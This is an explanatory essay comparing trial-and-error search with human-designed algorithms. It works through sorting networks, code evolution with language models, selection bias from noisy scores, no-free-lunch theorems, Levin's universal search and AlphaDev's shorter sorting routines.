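# When trial-and-error search beats designed algorithms, and what this says about understanding in machine learning

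## What counts as search, design and understanding

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list of numbers or adjusting the weights of a neural network during training. People find new algorithms in two main ways. They reason toward one from parts they already understand, or they have a computer generate many candidates, test each and keep the ones that score best. Most textbook algorithms came from reasoning, but trial and error on a computer has produced circuits, antennas, sorting programs and training rules for neural networks, some of which beat the methods experts had derived. Machine learning as a whole also tends to rely on trial and error. To make a neural network tell cats from dogs, a training procedure adjusts its weights until its answers are right, without anyone writing down the rule it uses.

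How much this record shows about the value of understanding depends on how one defines "trial and error" and "understanding". People use both terms loosely.

### Building with and without descriptions

In *Search versus design* (2020), Alex Flint describes design as a loop between construction and factorization. Construction means putting existing materials together until something works. Factorization means rearranging the result into parts that can each be described simply and accurately. A programmer might write one long, messy function, get it running, and then split off a chunk labeled "finds the minimum of a convex function, if you supply the function and a starting point". The programmer can then forget how the chunk works and remember only the label. Flint calls the label a "story" and sets a fairly demanding standard for its accuracy: someone who treats the part as though it really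 were that simple should not be harmed or surprised.

On this account, search is construction without factorization. Someone states an objective, and a loop builds a candidate, scores it and builds another. Nothing in the loop rewards a candidate for dividing neatly into parts. Flint also counts the training of neural networks as search. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, computes which small change to each weight would lower the network's error, makes that change and repeats. A trained cat-and-dog classifier has a simple story on the outside (picture in, label out), but nobody knows how to divide its inside into parts with stories of their own. A car has such stories at most levels of detail, which is why Flint would trust a car more.

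Flint expects search to yield tangled results because the great majority of possible programs are tangled. This argument is weaker when people have chosen the candidates so that tidy ones are common.

A few working definitions follow from this:

- **Search** means generating candidate solutions, scoring them and keeping the best, without needing a reason why a candidate works.
- **Design** means building a solution from parts whose behaviour one understands, guided by reasons for expecting it to work.
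- The **search space** is the set of candidates that a search is able to produce.
- The **evaluator** is the automatic test that gives each candidate its score.
- A **baseline** is the simpler or established method against which someone compares a new one.

Circle packing is a simple example of a search space and an evaluator. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) uses it as a test problem, where the goal is to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A candidate is a list of centres and radii. The evaluator checks that no circle overlaps another or sticks out of the square, then adds up the radii.

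Strictly, "brute-force search" means trying every candidate in the search space. Many people also use the term for any search that relies more on the number of trials than on insight, and almost all the famous cases are brute force only in this looser sense.

### A search small enough to finish by hand

Sorting networks are a good place to see strict brute force at work. A sorting network is a fixed list of compare-and-swap steps. Each step looks at two positions and swaps their contents if the larger value comes first. The list never changes in response to the data, which makes it convenient for hardware and for running steps in parallel. (AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system, later searched for short sorting programs at the level of processor instructions.)

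With three positions there are three possible steps: compare 1 with 2 (written 12), 1 with 3 (13), or 2 with 3 (23). The search space is the 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sequences of three steps. The evaluator tests each sequence on the eight possible inputs made of zeros and ones. Four of these (000, 001, 011, 111) are already in order and no step changes them, so only the other four can show that a sequence fails to sort.

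The sequence 12, 23, 13 sorts 010, 100 and 101 but fails on 110. Step 12 compares two ones and changes nothing. Step 23 swaps the last two digits, giving 101. Step 13 compares two ones again, so the output stays 101, which is out of order. The sequence therefore sorts seven of the eight possible inputs. Changing its last step to 12 makes it sort all eight.

Running all 27 through the same test leaves six that sort:

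- 12, 23, 12
- 13, 23, 12
- 23, 13, 12
- 23, 12, 23
- 13, 12, 23
- 12, 13, 23

Testing a sorting network on the eight possible strings of three zeros and ones is enough to show that it sorts every list of three numbers. This follows from the zero-one principle: a network that sorts every input of zeros and ones sorts every input. Suppose a network gets some list of numbers wrong, putting a larger number, say 7, ahead of a smaller one. We can replace every number in the original list that is at least 7 with a one, and every other number with a zero. This never reverses the order of two values, so each compare-and-swap step moves the zeros and ones just as it moved the numbers they stand for. (Where two values have become equal, a swap makes no visible difference.) The network therefore puts a one ahead of a zero, so any network that fails on some list of numbers also fails on an input of zeros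 and ones.

According to *Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks* (2014), the principle replaces the n! tests for n inputs, one for each possible ordering, with 2^n tests. That is more tests for three inputs (eight instead of six) but far fewer for nine (512 instead of 362,880).

The number of candidates is a much worse problem than the number of tests. With n inputs there are n(n−1)/2 possible steps, so there are (n(n−1)/2)^k sequences of k steps, as Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2014) note in *Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs*.

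| Inputs | Possible steps | Fewest steps that can sort | Sequences of that length | Tests per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 10^9 | 32 |
| 8 | 28 | 19 | about 3 × 10^27 | 256 |

An ordinary computer can get through a billion sequences. At a billion sequences per second, the eight-input case would take about 100 billion years.

Codish and colleagues nonetheless settled the nine-input case by exhaustive search, which was feasible only because they used mathematics to shrink the space. They had to rule out every network of 24 steps, about 2.2 × 10^37 of them. Many of these are the same network with the positions renumbered. With seven inputs, for example, there are 21 choices for the opening step, and all 21 are the same up to renumbering. By discarding duplicates, and also networks that another network makes redundant, they cut the space to about 3.3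 × 10^21 networks, each extending one of 914,444 opening sequences. This took a little over a week on a cluster of 144 processor cores, and a logic solver dealt with what remained in under 12 hours. They found that no 24-step network sorts nine inputs, so the 25-step network that Floyd had found in 1964 is as small as possible.

### How much knowledge goes in beforehand

Neither full enumeration nor random sampling uses knowledge of where good candidates lie. By checking every candidate, enumeration can establish that nothing better exists in the search space, as it did for Floyd's network. Random sampling doesn't provide that guarantee, but it works well when good candidates are common. For example, six of the 27 three-step sequences sort, so a random draw succeeds about two times in nine.

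Evolutionary search makes new candidates by altering or combining earlier ones that scored well. It relies on the assumption that good candidates tend to resemble one another, which holds in the sorting example. The sequence 12, 23, 13 passes seven of the eight tests, so an evolutionary search would probably keep it, and changing its last step produces a working network. The choice of permitted alterations brings in more knowledge. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) surveys methods that automate the choice of a neural network's layers and connections. Someone who knew something about neural networks chose the usual alterations in these methods, which include adding a layer, removing a layer, and adding a connection that skips over some layers.

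Gradient descent requires more structure. Candidates must vary continuously, and it must be possible to calculate how the score responds to a small change in each number. This calculation gives a direction for every step. A choice between compare-and-swap steps is all or nothing, so gradient descent does not apply to it directly. Elsken and colleagues describe a way around the same obstacle in network design, which is to replace the choice with a weighted blend of all the options, adjust the weights by gradient descent, and keep the option with the largest weight at the end.

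Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human text and code, bring in the most prior knowledge of all. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator. Its successor at Google DeepMind is AlphaEvolve. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, stress that the changes AlphaEvolve's language model makes to a program respect the programming language's syntax and draw on the logic of the parent programs and on advice from the human user, unlike random flips of characters. FunSearch used millions of samples from its model, while thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve.

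This kind of evolutionary search over programs is called code evolution, and it complicates the word "random". Gideoni and colleagues use a baseline that asks a language model for many independent programs and picks the best, with no evolution. The search method is about as crude as choosing sorting sequences at random, but the programs draw on human expertise, because the model's training data very likely included sorting networks. How elaborate a search is and how much knowledge it uses are therefore separate matters.

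Researchers also add knowledge to a search when they choose the form of the candidates. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of finding a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. One could add and remove edges directly, keeping each change that helps, or search among short programs that generate graphs. The best graph has a short, elegant description as code, while the many mediocre graphs on which an edge-by-edge search gets stuck may have none, so searching among programs builds in a preference for simplicity. This partly contradicts Flint's expectation of tangled results. For hard problems, however, the researchers mostly had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that themselves search for a solution, and they found those programs difficult to interpret.

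### Four things called understanding

When someone says that nobody understands a method, they could be denying any of four things.

They could mean that nobody *derived it in advance*. For three numbers a derivation is easy. The first two steps carry the largest number to the last position, and the third puts the other two in order. That gives 12, 23, 12 without any testing.

*Proving it correct* is a separate achievement. The eight tests and the zero-one principle together prove that each of the six networks sorts every list of three numbers, but the proof doesn't show how any of them does it. Proof can also come well after discovery. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a general construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, which concerns small sets that contain a line in every direction. Another Google system, Deep Think, then proved that the construction works,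 and a third, AlphaProof, wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

One can also *explain the mechanism afterwards*. The six surviving networks share a plan. The first two steps move either the smallest number to the front or the largest to the back, and the last step orders the remaining pair. The enumeration did not use this plan. An explanation worked out after the method exists is called post-hoc, and it gets harder to produce as programs grow. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* that a high score in code evolution can come from new algorithmic structure, from retuned numbers in an old strategy, from recombining ideas the language model had already absorbed, or from overfitting, meaning the program does well on the evaluator's tests and little else. The score does not distinguish these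 cases, so Pelleriti and colleagues had to go back into the recorded runs, remove pieces of programs, adjust constants and see what changed.

Another kind of understanding is *predicting where a method will fail*, which may matter most to people who rely on it. The faulty sequence 12, 23, 13 fails exactly when the third number is smaller than both of the others, because that number has to move up two places and the sequence moves it only one. This mechanism is small enough that we can find its failures by inspecting it. Failures can be harder to predict in code evolution. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had improved on the public tests of programming-contest problems and scored them again on private tests. On one problem, the program from a system called OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points, while the program from another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its public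 score had gone up.

Methods that people build by hand can also lack a derivation or a proof, so the absence of either is not a reliable sign that a method came from search. Hoos (2008), in *Computer-Aided Design of High-Performance Algorithms*, observes that the best algorithms for hard practical problems such as scheduling depend on heuristic mechanisms, rules of thumb that demonstrably help in tests but cannot be analysed theoretically.

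### Why most real methods are mixtures

Somebody has to set up a search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user of AlphaEvolve supplies a statement of the problem, an initial program (usually a naive one) and a scoring function that the system cannot modify. Hoos proposed much the same division of labour in 2008, in which the human specifies the set of possible algorithms, the problem instances to test them on and the measure of performance, and the computer explores that set.

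These choices count as design because people make them for reasons. In architecture search, researchers noticed that good hand-built networks repeat a small motif. They therefore searched for a single motif and stacked copies of it, which Elsken and colleagues report was about seven times faster than searching for whole networks. Their survey adds that prior knowledge shrinks the search space but also introduces human bias, which may rule out anything truly new. Researchers can try to leave that knowledge out by searching over elementary mathematical operations, but *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) warns that this takes significantly more computation. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) makes the same tradeoff by considering only networks with mirror symmetry, because the full space is too large to search at that size.

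The results of a search also depend on the starting program, and the best one is hard to predict. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a code-evolution task, reordering database tables so that a language model could reuse earlier work, in which the search got stuck because the starting program was too simple. In another task, scheduling for cloud computing, starting from a simple greedy program led to better results than starting from a stronger published policy, because the search stayed close to the stronger policy. Based on trial and error, the paper recommends starting from three to five varied programs.

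Design by experts also involves search. According to Hoos, experts produce fast algorithms by adding a mechanism, running some benchmarks, keeping the mechanism unless it hurts performance, and repeating this until they reach their target or their deadline. They try few combinations, choose them ad hoc, and seldom go back to remove a part that has stopped helping. Hoos calls the resulting algorithms the product of "very limited search in extremely large design spaces".

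Flint offers some informal evidence on the other side. While writing a small program over about five hours, Flint stopped every ten minutes to note what was going on and found almost nothing that resembled search. It felt like following familiar recipes. But Flint concedes that the program mostly connected existing services and involved little algorithmic difficulty. Hoos is describing problems that have no recipes yet, which include most of the contested cases, so I put more weight on Hoos here.

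### Three different contests

Claims that search beats design tend to run together three comparisons, and a win in one of them is weak evidence about the others.

The most direct comparison tests an algorithm found by search against one that an expert derived for the same task. The expert's method is the baseline, and the result's meaning depends heavily on whether the baseline was tuned as much as the found algorithm and whether the search started from the expert's method.

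Another kind of comparison is between simple and elaborate search. For example, Gideoni and colleagues compare plain sampling from a language model with full evolutionary systems. If plain sampling performs about as well, the extra machinery adds little. But because both methods are search, the result doesn't show whether a mathematician could have reasoned their way to the same program.

The broadest and oldest comparison is between general learning and hand-coded knowledge. For example, one chess program might learn from games, while another uses advice from strong players that programmers have written into it. People also design much of the learning program, including its network, training rule and measure of success, but it gets its knowledge of chess from the games.

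## Why trying many candidates can beat reasoning, and when it cannot

People who run a search can find a better algorithm than an expert who understands the problem far better. One reason is that checking an answer often takes much less work than deriving it. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives the example of finding the largest solution of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120 = 0. The general formula for cubic equations is long and easy to get wrong. But a theorem from algebra implies that any whole-number solution must divide 120, which leaves 32 candidates (16 positive and 16 negative), and checking each one takes a few multiplications. Trying all 32 turns up 2, 5 and −12. A cubic has at most three solutions, so the largest is 5. This search still relied heavily on reasoning, because the theorem cut infinitely many candidates down to 32.

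Achille and Soatto point out that someone who has never studied mathematics could prove a theorem by going through all possible proofs until a reliable checker accepts one. The only obstacle is the time this takes, which is usually enormous.

Reasoning also depends on a model of the problem, and models leave out facts that can affect a test run even if nobody has thought of them. Hoos describes how designers of fast algorithms tend to assume that their choices are independent, so that if mechanism X beats Y once, it always will. But X may win only in combination with A, and lose with B or C. Suppose a program has ten either-or choices. A designer who starts from one version and flips each choice separately tests 11 of the 1,024 possible versions. Testing all 1,024 would pick up every interaction, including ones nobody suspected.

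Designers also keep to solutions they can describe. On Flint's account of design they have to, so they never consider an algorithm that works well but has no simple description. Expectations about what is possible narrow their options further. Levin, in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, recalls a seminar in which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov challenged colleagues over how many steps multiplication needs. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a much faster method than the school one, which takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. Until then, it was natural to think that no method could do much better than that. Because Karatsuba was a mathematician and not a search program, his discovery is stronger evidence against trusting intuition about what is impossible than against reasoning.

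Sometimes a designed algorithm loses because its designer had a different goal. Dijkstra's classical shortest-path algorithm has a guaranteed worst-case running time, but such guarantees often fail to predict speed in practice. Hoos notes that the algorithm is too slow for road networks with over a million junctions, and that later methods solve realistic route-planning problems up to a million times faster. People designed those methods too, and made them faster by optimizing for speed on actual road networks. A trial-and-error search would optimize for the same thing if its evaluator timed candidates on those networks.

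### What the best of many draws is worth

Suppose candidates' scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 100 points and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of the scores fall between 90 and 110. The table shows how the expected score of the best candidate rises with the number of candidates.

| Candidates tried | Standard deviations above average | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
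| 10 | 1.5 | 115 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 125 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 139 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 149 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 6.4 | 164 |

No exact formula exists for these values in general. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* uses numerical methods to obtain 2.508 for a hundred draws and about 6.45 for ten billion. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the value for n draws as (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which works up to a hundred million draws.

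Returns diminish steeply. The best of the first hundred candidates scores 25 points above the average, testing another 9,900 adds about 14 points, and testing 990,000 more adds about 10. An upper bound on the gain from n candidates is √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so doubling the bound requires raising n to the fourth power.

Whether this is enough to beat an expert depends on how far the expert's method scores above the average candidate. If the expert's method scores 130, about one candidate in 740 beats it, and a search of 3,000 candidates has a 98% chance of finding one. If it scores 150, only one candidate in 3.5 million beats it, and at 160 only one in a billion does.

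Improving the source of the candidates can therefore help more than drawing more of them. Raising the average by 10 points does as much good as going from 10,000 candidates to a million. This helps explain why language models are such useful generators, even in a crude search.

The figures are based on a normal distribution, whose thin tail makes very high scores extremely rare. If scores followed an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, the best of a million would be about 13 standard deviations above average, and every tenfold increase in candidates would add another 2.3. Researchers usually don't know the shape of the tail before running the search.

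Evolutionary search can avoid the diminishing returns by moving the starting point after each round. The best of 1,000 independent draws is 3.2 standard deviations above average. Ten rounds of 100 draws, each varying the previous round's winner with the same spread, would gain 25 standard deviations with the same number of tests. This calculation is idealised, because most changes to an already good program make it worse, but even a small fraction of that gain would beat independent sampling.

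### How noise flatters the winner

The scores so far have been exact, but in practice a score often depends partly on luck, such as which test cases came up or how busy the computer was. The candidate with the highest score then tends to be both good and lucky, so its score overstates its quality, an effect called selection bias. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, warn that the resulting disappointment can be substantial.

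If both the true qualities and the noise follow normal distributions, then:

expected true gain = observed gain × (true variance ÷ total variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the total variance is the true variance plus the noise variance. When the noise is as large as the real differences between candidates, the true variance is half of the total.

If the same candidates, with a true standard deviation of 10 points, are measured with noise that also has a standard deviation of 10, their observed scores have a standard deviation of √(100 + 100), or about 14.1. The highest scorer of 100 will score about 35 points above average, of which about 18 are real. Selection without noise would have found a candidate 25 points above average, so the noise lowers the winner's true quality by about 7 points and inflates its score by about 18. With a million candidates, the winner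 scores 69 points above average but is really about 34 above. Trying more candidates still improves the winner's true quality, but it also inflates the winner's score more.

One remedy is to test each candidate more times. Averaging four runs cuts the noise variance from 100 to 25. With a total of 100 runs, testing 25 candidates four times each gives the winner an expected true gain of 17.6 points, almost the same as the 17.7 from testing 100 candidates once each. But the winner's score overstates its quality by only about 4 points instead of 18. Another remedy is to test the winner again on fresh cases and report only the new score, because the luck that helped it win doesn't affect that score.

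The winner's estimate can be too high even when all the candidates are equally good. An example from Smith and Winkler, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all truly worth zero, with estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, yet the highest of the three averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which in this setting amount to moving each estimate toward the average. When every candidate has been tested equally, this lowers the winner's estimate but doesn't change which candidate wins. When some have been tested less than others, it can also change the winner.

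An evaluator that covers every case, like the eight tests for three-input sorting networks, has no noise and produces no selection bias, but few evaluators are that good. The search that found Lion, a rule for training neural networks, scored candidates on small proxy tasks that needed little compute, and it had trouble with candidates that overfitted those tasks. Noisy scores cause similar trouble in searches over designs for AI agents.

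Errors that are rare but huge are worse than ordinary noise. If one candidate in a million triggers a bug that gives it a perfect score, a search of a hundred candidates will almost never trigger the bug, but a search of ten million almost certainly will, and it will select a buggy candidate as the best one. The formula above doesn't account for this because it assumes normally distributed noise.

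### The no-free-lunch theorem

A famous theorem seems to imply that no search method can be better than guessing. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of candidates X and a finite set of possible scores Y. A "problem" is any assignment of a score to every candidate, so there are |Y|^|X| problems. An algorithm chooses which candidate to test next using only the candidates it has already tested and their scores, and it never tests the same one twice. Write d for a sequence of m scores. The theorem states that for any two algorithms a and b:

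Σ P(d | problem, m, a) = Σ P(d | problem, m, b)

where both sums run over all possible problems. In words, if every problem is equally likely, any two algorithms have the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. They therefore have the same average performance on any measure that depends only on the scores.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give an example with four candidates that can each score 0 or 1, which makes 16 possible problems. Suppose an algorithm tests candidate A and gets a 1. Eight problems fit that result, and each of the other three candidates scores 1 in four of them and 0 in the other four. The result for A therefore doesn't help the algorithm choose what to test next, and neither will any later result. On average over all 16 problems, an algorithm that moves toward better scores does no better than one that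 moves toward worse ones.

Igel and Toussaint also give the average number of tests until the first success in this situation. With n good candidates in a space of size |X|, it is (|X| + 1)/(n + 1). Six of the 27 three-step sequences in the sorting example sort correctly, so trying them in random order takes (27 + 1)/(6 + 1) = 4 tests on average.

The theorem counts tests of distinct candidates and ignores computing time. It does not cover methods that use the problem's internal structure, such as branch and bound, which evaluates partial solutions to discard many candidates at once. It applies equally to black-box methods that an expert derived and those that a search found, so design has no advantage under it unless the designer knows something about the problem.

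The no free lunch theorem doesn't rule out success on real problems, mainly because it averages over all |Y|^|X| possible problems, most of which are patternless. According to *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019), Hutter called the theorem a "myth" with little practical implication, because people rarely want the maximum of a white-noise function.

Igel and Toussaint make this objection precise. They show that for a smaller set of equally likely problems, all algorithms perform equally if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling any problem's scores among the candidates always gives a problem that is also in the set. In the example with four candidates, only 31 of the 65,535 possible non-empty sets of problems have this property. That count is weak evidence about real problems, which are not a random selection.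 Their stronger argument is that in many real problems, similar candidates never differ by the full range of scores. Shuffling could put the best score right next to the worst, producing a problem outside the set, so the theorem doesn't apply. For candidates described by real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) found that no such theorem holds except in a few extreme cases.

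Knowing that the theorem does not apply to a problem is not enough to choose an algorithm for it. Wolpert and Macready stress that the existence of structure in a problem does not by itself justify preferring one algorithm over another. The person choosing has to know what the structure is and pick an algorithm that fits it. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) supports this with a second theorem, in which algorithms again come out equal when averaged over all possible distributions of problems. Wolpert and Macready's example of a good fit is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities, where years of research have produced algorithms suited to the cases researchers care about. They also warn against generalising from results on a few sample problems, a reasonable worry about many of the benchmarks used to show that one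 search method beats another.

### Levin's universal search

On the other side, a theorem states that one fixed search procedure is nearly as good as the best possible algorithm for any problem whose answers can be checked. Levin worked it out around 1970. By his account, Kolmogorov found the idea too abstract but agreed to let him include it in a short paper, which appeared in 1973.

The procedure runs all possible programs, giving more time to shorter ones. It works in rounds:

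1. In round k, run every program of length ℓ up to k bits for 2^(k−ℓ) steps.
2. Check anything the programs output, and stop if it solves the problem.
3. Otherwise, go on to round k + 1.

For example, a 3-bit program that needs eight steps, including the check, finishes in round 6, because 2^(6−3) = 8. Round k takes at most 2^k steps because the programs use a code in which no program is the beginning of another. The six rounds therefore take at most 126 steps. In general, if some program of ℓ bits solves the problem in T steps, Levin's search takes roughly 2^ℓ × T steps.

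The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program, not on the size of the input. *the best algorithm ever* (2023) applies this to factoring, which is splitting a number into primes. If any program can factor large numbers in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits, then Levin's search can too. So we could have a factoring algorithm that is fast in this sense without knowing how to factor quickly.

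This factor makes the method useless for almost anything. A 100-bit program is about as long as a dozen characters of text, but its factor is 2^100, or about 10^30. If the program runs in a microsecond, the search takes about 40 million billion years. Levin points out that each bit wasted by the programming language doubles the search time.

Levin nevertheless doubts that the constants have to be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping around in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which suggests to Levin that we have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. Levin calls this "just a feeling", but poses a formal version as an open question, asking whether every algorithm for such search problems can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of cases.

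Prior knowledge is the practical way to shrink the constant. Achille and Soatto credit Ray Solomonoff, a founder of this theory, with observing that experience allows shorter descriptions of useful programs, for instance by reusing parts of earlier solutions. If experience shortens the description of the 100-bit program to 40 bits, the search takes about 13 days instead of 40 million billion years. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information the training data and the solution share.

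In *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) proved a limit on searches that learn about candidates only through their scores. Under strict conditions, each bit of structural knowledge built into the search can at most halve the number of candidates left to score, so a search with little such knowledge needs exponentially many trials. One condition is that the score shows only whether a candidate reproduces the target exactly, so many real searches are easier.

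Achille and Soatto conclude that a system with unlimited time can solve every checkable problem by brute force without learning anything that would help it with the next one. They call such systems "savants". A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of insight unless we also know how much computation the system used to find it.

### What blind search needs

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are 100^10 combinations, so a burglar trying them blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. But if the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about 50 attempts each, or 500 in total.

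The clicks help because they reward partial progress. Silva measures how much a problem lacks such rewards by its "coupling width", the largest number of choices that must change together before the score changes. In one family of problems with 40 yes-or-no choices, the best possible search needs 21 tests on average if each choice affects the score separately, 2,047 if the choices affect it only in blocks of ten, and about 550 billion if all 40 must be right at once.

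In a related family of Silva's problems, a search by score has to get every choice right at once, but someone who looks at the target data itself can work out each hidden choice with a few arithmetic operations, so reasoning far outperforms search. But such methods only solve problems with the structure they exploit. Silva built a system that combines both approaches to look for short programs behind number sequences and simple cellular automata (grids of cells that update by fixed rules). It succeeded on 606 of 2,095 distinct targets.

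Trial and error also has to preserve partial progress. Simon imagines two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts. The other doesn't, so an unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. If they have a 1% chance of being interrupted each time they add a part, the second takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon concludes that complex things produced by trial and error will tend to consist of stable parts within parts, because those are the ones that have time to form. This is another reason to doubt Flint's expectation that search yields tangles, at least when the search builds on working pieces.

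Search works better when small changes to a candidate usually have small effects. Moving one circle slightly in a packing problem changes the result slightly, so a good packing has other good packings nearby. Changing a random character in a program usually breaks it, and the failure doesn't show which change would have helped. When a language model makes the edits, small changes to a program are more likely to have small effects.

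The score must also be faithful, meaning it goes up when the candidate gets better at the real task. Suppose Simon's safe also clicks at 1% of the wrong settings. Each dial then has about two settings that click, so the burglar has about 970 combinations on average to try on the handle, which is still manageable. If 10% of wrong settings click, about 24 billion combinations remain. A slightly unreliable signal may be good enough when there is a reliable final test, but small errors multiply when a solution has many parts.

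Search can work even when good candidates are rare, provided each test is fast enough. If one candidate in a million works and a test takes a millisecond, finding one takes about 17 minutes on average. If each test means training a neural network for an hour, the same search takes 114 years on one machine. This is why researchers often use proxy tasks, which are faster to run but less faithful to the real task.

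Without clues from partial progress, faster computers make little difference. Each extra dial on the safe multiplies the number of combinations by 100, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only one and a half more dials. In a search for programs, it can handle programs only ten bits longer, or about one character. Adding components to a search space has the same problem. Hoos expects larger spaces to contain better algorithms, but warns that the search may never find them, so there may be no practical gain.

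## Sorting and matrix multiplication programs found by machine search

Short sorting programs and methods for multiplying small matrices are good test cases for search because a computer can check exactly whether a candidate is correct, so an incorrect one can't pass by luck.

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987), an early program-search system, tried every sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, until one computed the desired function. For the function that returns −1, 0 or 1 according to a number's sign, it found a program of four instructions with no jumps, where most programmers would have written a comparison and a jump. The program doubles the number, which pushes the sign into a one-bit flag, and then does arithmetic with the flag.

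Enumeration gets too slow as programs grow, so later superoptimizers make random changes to a single program. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken's 2013 superoptimizer scores each changed program on correctness and speed. It usually keeps improvements and sometimes accepts a worse program to avoid getting stuck.

### AlphaDev's game

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, looked for better routines for sorting three, four or five numbers. Sorting functions in software libraries split long lists into small pieces and call such a routine on each piece, so computers run these routines trillions of times a day. Their system, AlphaDev, treats writing a routine as a game for one player:

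1. The player sees the program so far, along with the contents of the processor's registers and memory after the program has run on a set of test inputs.
2. The player adds one instruction. It might copy a value, compare two values, or copy a value only if the last comparison came out a certain way.
3. The game runs the longer program on the test inputs and gives a reward for correct output, minus a penalty for length or running time.
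4. The game repeats these steps up to a fixed limit.

Choosing the next instruction is hard because one wrong instruction can ruin the whole program. AlphaDev uses an extension of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that plays chess and Go. A neural network estimates which instructions are promising and how much reward the game is likely to bring. A tree search then tries many continuations, mostly ones the network rates highly but also some the search has rarely tried. AlphaDev picks its next instruction at random, favouring those the search tried most often. Training moves the network's estimates toward the results of the search, so the next search starts from better estimates.

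The researchers contributed knowledge too. They chose a small set of instructions, banned illegal ones such as comparing two memory locations, and removed many duplicates by fixing the order in which programs read memory and use registers.

The behavior of a program that only compares and moves numbers depends only on their relative order. If it sorts lists of a given length correctly for every possible order, including ties, then it sorts every list of that length correctly. There are 13 such orders for three numbers and 541 for five.

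The table shows the number of instructions in the shortest programs AlphaDev found. The human benchmarks are sorting networks, or programs that choose between sorting networks when the length of the list can vary.

| Task | AlphaDev | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three numbers | 17 | 18 |
| Exactly four | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly five | 42 | 46 |
| Up to three | 21 | 33 |
| Up to four | 37 | 66 |
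| Up to five | 63 | 115 |

The benchmarks for fixed lengths can be calculated from the number of compare-and-swap steps in a sorting network. Each step takes four instructions, and each number takes one instruction to load and one to store. A network for three numbers has three steps, which makes 3 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 18 instructions. Four numbers need five steps (28 instructions), and five numbers need nine (46). No sorting network for these sizes has fewer steps, so a shorter program has to use fewer instructions within the steps.

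### The swap move

AlphaDev's program for three numbers does this with a shortcut that Mankowitz and colleagues call the swap move. It improves the network 23, 13, 12, one of the six that sort three numbers. Suppose the first step has already put the last two numbers in order, and call the three numbers A, B and C, so that B is at most C. The other two steps then work as follows:

- Step 13 compares A with C. It leaves min(A, C) in front and max(A, C) at the end.
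- Step 12 compares min(A, C) with B. It leaves min(A, B, C) in front and max(min(A, C), B) in the middle.

But B is at most C, so min(A, B, C) always equals min(A, B). Computing min(A, B) directly saves one instruction. For example, if the numbers are 9, 2 and 7, the front gets min(9, 2) = 2, the middle gets max(7, 2) = 7 and the end gets 9.

The argument is easy to follow once someone points it out. Experts may have missed it because they treated compare-and-swap as a ready-made unit. Doing so keeps large programs manageable, as Flint describes, but it can hide savings like this one. AlphaDev works with individual instructions, so it can use half of a compare-and-swap step.

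AlphaDev also found a "copy move" for part of a sorting network for eight numbers. Earlier steps guarantee that D is at least min(A, C), so min(A, C, D) can be replaced with min(A, C), which again saves one instruction.

For lists of up to four numbers, the human benchmark checks the length of the list and calls a separate sorting network for each length. AlphaDev found a different overall plan, which sorts the first three numbers and, if there is a fourth, uses a simplified routine to put it in place. When AlphaDev minimised program length, its variable-length programs were 36% to 45% shorter than the benchmarks. Length is a poor guide to speed in programs with jumps, though, and when AlphaDev minimised measured running time instead, the programs were only about 4% to 6% faster.

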